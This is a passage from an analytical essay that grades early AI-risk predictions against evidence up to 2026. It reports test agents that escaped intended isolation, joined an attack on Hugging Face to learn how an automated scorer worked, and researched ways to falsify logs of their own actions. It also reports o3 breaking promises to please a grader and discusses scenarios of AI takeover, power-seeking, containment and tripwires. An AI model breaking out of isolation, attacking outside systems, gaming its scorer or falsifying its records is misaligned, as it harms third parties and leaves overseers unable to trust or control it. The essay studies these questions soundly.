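A much larger case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An error in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible to complete honestly, and those agents looked for other ways to get a passing score. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to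 steal answers.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. The exact numbers may therefore be off, but the general point that agents went to great lengths to fool a scorer doesn't depend on them. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

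Bostrom gets more credit for this than Omohundro, who predicted that almost all systems would protect their measurements of success from corruption. Omohundro reasoned that an agent that really values winning at chess gains nothing from a false record of victories. The agents in July behaved more as if they valued the score itself.

### Seeking power and resisting correction

Omohundro warned that a robot would break into other machines, and AI agents did this in 2026. METR found that the agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR examined contained small falsifications.

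But the agents sought access to Hugging Face for a narrow purpose. METR doesn't describe them as trying to gain lasting control of anything, and they were trying to deceive an automated scorer, not the people in charge. Ajeya Cotra, the researcher behind Bio Anchors and one of the investigators, gives a more alarming personal assessment in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the known cases of cheating six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that another jump of the same size in ambition, cooperation and deceptiveness could lead agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, and that they would probably be capable of it within six months. Her judgment is based on a close reading of the evidence, but there is no agreed scale for measuring "halfway".

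Some evidence points the other way. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and worked out how much each model favoured outcomes that would give an AI power. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by coercion. The models' preference for other kinds of power was moderate and didn't change with size.

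Mazeika and colleagues also asked models multiple-choice questions about futures in which the model's own preferences had flipped. The larger the model, the more its answers disfavored futures that reversed its strongest preferences. Bostrom and Omohundro both predicted that agents would want to keep their goals. However, Mazeika and colleagues say that these answers don't indicate active resistance.

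This claim deserves about half credit. The agents showed that a system can use forbidden means to reach an ordinary goal, which is the core of instrumental convergence. They didn't show that a system will seek long-term power or resist correction.

### Coherent goals

A utility maximizer needs consistent preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no utility function can describe its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that such cycles became rarer as language models grew, falling below 1 percent of sampled triples in the largest. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60 percent of the time. On this evidence, language models were becoming more like the idealized utility maximizer.

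Newer experiments complicate this account. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applied a stricter test to seven models. Suppose a model picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time. If its choices come from one ranking plus random noise, it should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. A rate of 65 percent would break this rule without creating a cycle. In nearly all cases, the models broke the rule more than a single noisy ranking could explain. Asked which person a runaway car should hit, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete.

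Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model mixes several consistent rankings, perhaps because it learned from millions of authors with incompatible values. One of the seven models appeared to have a single ranking for the car dilemmas. All seven were fairly small, so the largest models might be more consistent, as Mazeika and colleagues' results would imply.

Even consistent preferences may not drive behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that seven models had stable rankings of outcomes. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. A maximizer would try harder for an outcome it ranked highly. Blind judges preferred the texts written for high-ranked outcomes 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.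 When Zhou and Ackerman urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time, so the models could have written better texts.

The models wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful, which suggests that the sponsor's offer had some influence and weakens the objection that they didn't take it seriously.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how models fail. Hägele works in a research programme run by Anthropic, and the team asked each model the same question many times. They divided its error into bias, which is a consistent lean towards the wrong answer, and variance, which is scatter between attempts. A maximizer with the wrong goal would show mostly bias. A "hot mess" would show mostly variance. The measure they used is

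incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance).

This share rose as models reasoned or acted for longer. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. In an invented example, a model with a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10 has a total error of 0.40 and an incoherence of 25 percent. A better model, with a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.06, has a total error of only 0.08 but an incoherence of 75 percent. A rise in incoherence therefore doesn't mean that advanced models behave more randomly overall.

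Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. The attack on Hugging Face fits that prediction poorly, since hundreds of agents spent days on one aim. It does fit a warning in their paper. The score in their tests measured what the researchers wanted, but they worried that consistent pursuit of the wrong target could become the main kind of error where a score doesn't.

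Cotra describes some of the agents volunteering for experiments so that the group could learn something, even though they risked failing their own tasks. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do that, but one that cared about the group's success might.

### Knowing what people value

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that one part of the early case for AI risk had failed. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others had expected it to be extremely hard to write down what people value in a form a machine could use. Barnett concluded that this was turning out to be easier than they had thought, because GPT-4 could judge whether an outcome was good about as well as an ordinary person, and anyone could inspect its answers.

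Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had never doubted that a powerful AI would *understand* human values, and that the difficulty was making it care about them. The texts give them some support. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that an AI might well realise that its programmers had meant something else, and carry on anyway because its goal was what they had written. Barnett had anticipated this reply and said that his point was about specifying values, not about whether a machine could understand them.

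Grace had made a related argument a year before Barnett. Yudkowsky had claimed that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could lead to a future that repeats one perfect moment forever. Grace answered that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks very wrong, but programs that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might forget it, just as someone listing human values from memory might forget one of them.

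The early writers seem to have been too pessimistic about giving a machine a usable description of human values, but a machine that has the description may still not act on it. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, the late version of o3 had learned from the documents that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, yet it usually broke its promise if it thought the grader preferred results. This is close to what Yudkowsky's side had in mind, though safety training might have changed this behavior.

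Some of the values that models express are also odd. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When asked directly, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's. This preference might be a slightly distorted copy of human values or a sign of something stranger. Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that it may have little effect on what the model does.

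### Sudden takeoff

No AI project has left the rest of the world behind in weeks. From late 2022 to 2026, several companies released a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last, and competitors usually caught up within months. If Yudkowsky's 2008 claim covered the whole progression from weak AI to systems that can do much of a programmer's job, it was wrong.

If Yudkowsky's warning was about what happens once AI can improve itself without human help, nobody can grade it yet. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, mostly because of AI, which shows that the feedback he described is real. But a doubling is far below the speed he had in mind, since making 20 years of progress in four weeks would be a speed-up of about 260 times.

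In an AI Frontiers article he co-wrote, the law professor Peter Salib argues that AI self-improvement might stall because a rational AI might hesitate to create a more powerful successor if it couldn't be sure the successor would share its goals. Humans face the same problem and are building more powerful AI anyway, so this is not a strong reason to expect restraint.

### If the warning is only about stronger systems

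In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, that the systems will end up with strange preferences, and that a superintelligent one would kill everyone in pursuit of those preferences. Their warning is about machines that outperform humanity at almost everything, and no such machines exist.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, criticised arguments of this kind in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks pessimists treat a vague argument about incentives as proof, and assume that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that its models are psychologically much more complicated than that. Amodei still accepts that AI could seek power in other ways. He has a financial interest in the question, since he runs a company that sells AI.

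Defenders of the older argument replied that the danger comes from being very good at getting results, so systems that aren't yet good enough to be dangerous don't disprove it. They added that a company that wants an AI to carry out long and difficult projects will have to train it to overcome obstacles. People sympathetic to Amodei answered that an AI might understand that seizing power would help with its task, yet have no motivation to do it, because its training had shaped it to write code.

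The disagreement is over whether the ability to achieve difficult things can be separated from a general drive to remove obstacles. Humans provide evidence for both sides. Reaching the Moon took relentless planning towards a distant goal, but most experts in most jobs work largely from trained habit.

Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably limit their claim to stronger systems, but they then have to treat evidence from today's systems the same way whether it helps or hurts their case. Suppose their view gave an incident like the attack on Hugging Face a 60 percent chance by the end of 2026, and a sceptic's view gave it 20 percent. The incident then favours their view by 3 to 1. If nothing like it had happened, the evidence would have favoured the sceptic's view by 2 to 1 (80 ÷ 40). Anyone who says that today's systems provide no evidence about superintelligence has to use a ratio of 1 for both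 results, and so can't cite the attack as support.

Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a dangerous AI behaves well until it can win, makes it harder to find evidence against the warning, because safe and dangerous systems would both behave well. Bad behaviour is more informative. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their plans in messages that investigators later read, so they were not hiding their intentions until they could win, though Cotra thinks they could easily have been sneakier if they had focused on fooling humans.

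Some results could still count against the defenders. If the gap that Højmark and colleagues measured shrank as models became more capable, without anyone training on that test, it would suggest that stronger optimization does not always produce stronger attachment to the score. It would also count against them if companies gave agents months-long projects with real chances to gain lasting access, and tools that read the agents' internal workings found no sign of an attempt or a hidden plan. If defenders would dismiss both results, only the catastrophe itself could test their prediction.

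### Rival forecasts

Hanson did well on the pace of AI but badly on its form. In 2008 he expected many small improvements spread across many organisations, which describes the years so far better than Yudkowsky's prediction of a single runaway project. But *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world in which software copies of human brains arrive before other AI reaches human level, and nobody is close to making such a copy.

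Eric Drexler, an engineer, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI would arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, and that these could automate AI research without any single agent in charge. AI now does a growing share of AI research, and no single agent directs it. But companies also sell general-purpose models as agents that handle long, loosely defined projects. The incident in July suggests that bounded tasks offer less protection than one might hope, because agents with separate tasks formed a larger group that nobody had planned.

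The researcher Paul Christiano probably came closest. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he argued that society would lose control to AI gradually, not through one system suddenly seizing it. He expected machine learning to keep getting better at whatever people can measure, at the expense of what they want, and thought training might also produce systems that seek influence because seeking it earns good scores. The o3 results and the attack on Hugging Face both fit the idea of systems that pursue what is measured. His larger claim about a gradual loss of control remains untested.

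Christiano also had an easier task, because by 2019 researchers had published examples of game-playing programs that scored points without playing as intended. In 2008 Omohundro had few such examples and no language models to learn from, so a grader who accounts for difficulty should narrow the gap in credit between them.

Sceptics' claims deserve the same scrutiny. Grace described several ways the world might look if the standard argument had gaps. In one, most demand is for systems that transform inputs in a known way, as early chatbots and image generators did. That fits 2022 better than 2026, when agents are widely used. In another, AI systems pursue many different goals and rarely do anything shocking, which held up fairly well until July 2026. Despite its doubts about maximizers, AI Frontiers warned in May 2025 that reinforcement learning might revive the old danger, and the evidence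 from o3 supports that caution.

### Grades under all five methods

The early warnings are hard to score strictly because the writers rarely gave dates or probabilities. Omohundro said that his drives would appear in "sufficiently advanced" systems. Chess programs beat every human and have never resisted shutdown, but he can reply that they aren't advanced in the right way. Bostrom said only that a system *might* seize its reward, which is true but had little chance of being proved wrong.

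Grading by closeness fails for the same reason, except that Yudkowsky did say how long a takeoff would last.

The comparison grades use rivals who published before the evidence appeared. Barnett and Amodei were interpreting results they had already seen, so the comparison for values and coherence uses Grace instead.

Credit for preparations depends on what the early writers asked people to do. Bostrom discussed isolating an AI from the outside world and setting "tripwires" that shut it down if it misbehaves. Both would have been useful in July. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents but had done it badly. Yudkowsky's colleagues spent years on the mathematics of ideal agents. That work has been less useful for language models so far, though it might matter more for the stronger systems they had in mind.

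| Claim | Strict scoring | Closeness | Parts | Comparison with rivals | Preparations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will game its measure of success | True, but said only that it might | No date | High | Ahead of most sceptics, level with Christiano | High |
| AI will seek power and resist correction | No threshold to test | No date | About half | Slightly ahead of Grace | High for isolation and tripwires |
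| AI will pursue one coherent goal | Not yet testable for self-improving AI | No date | Low so far | Behind Grace | Low so far |
| Human values will be hard to put into a machine | Depends on the reading | No date | Low for describing them, open for making AI act on them | Behind Grace on describing them | Low so far |
| Takeoff will last weeks or hours | Not yet testable | Not yet testable | Feedback real, speed not yet testable | Behind Hanson and Christiano so far | Not yet testable |
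| Superintelligent AI will destroy humanity | Not yet testable | Not yet testable | Not yet testable | Not yet testable | Not yet testable |
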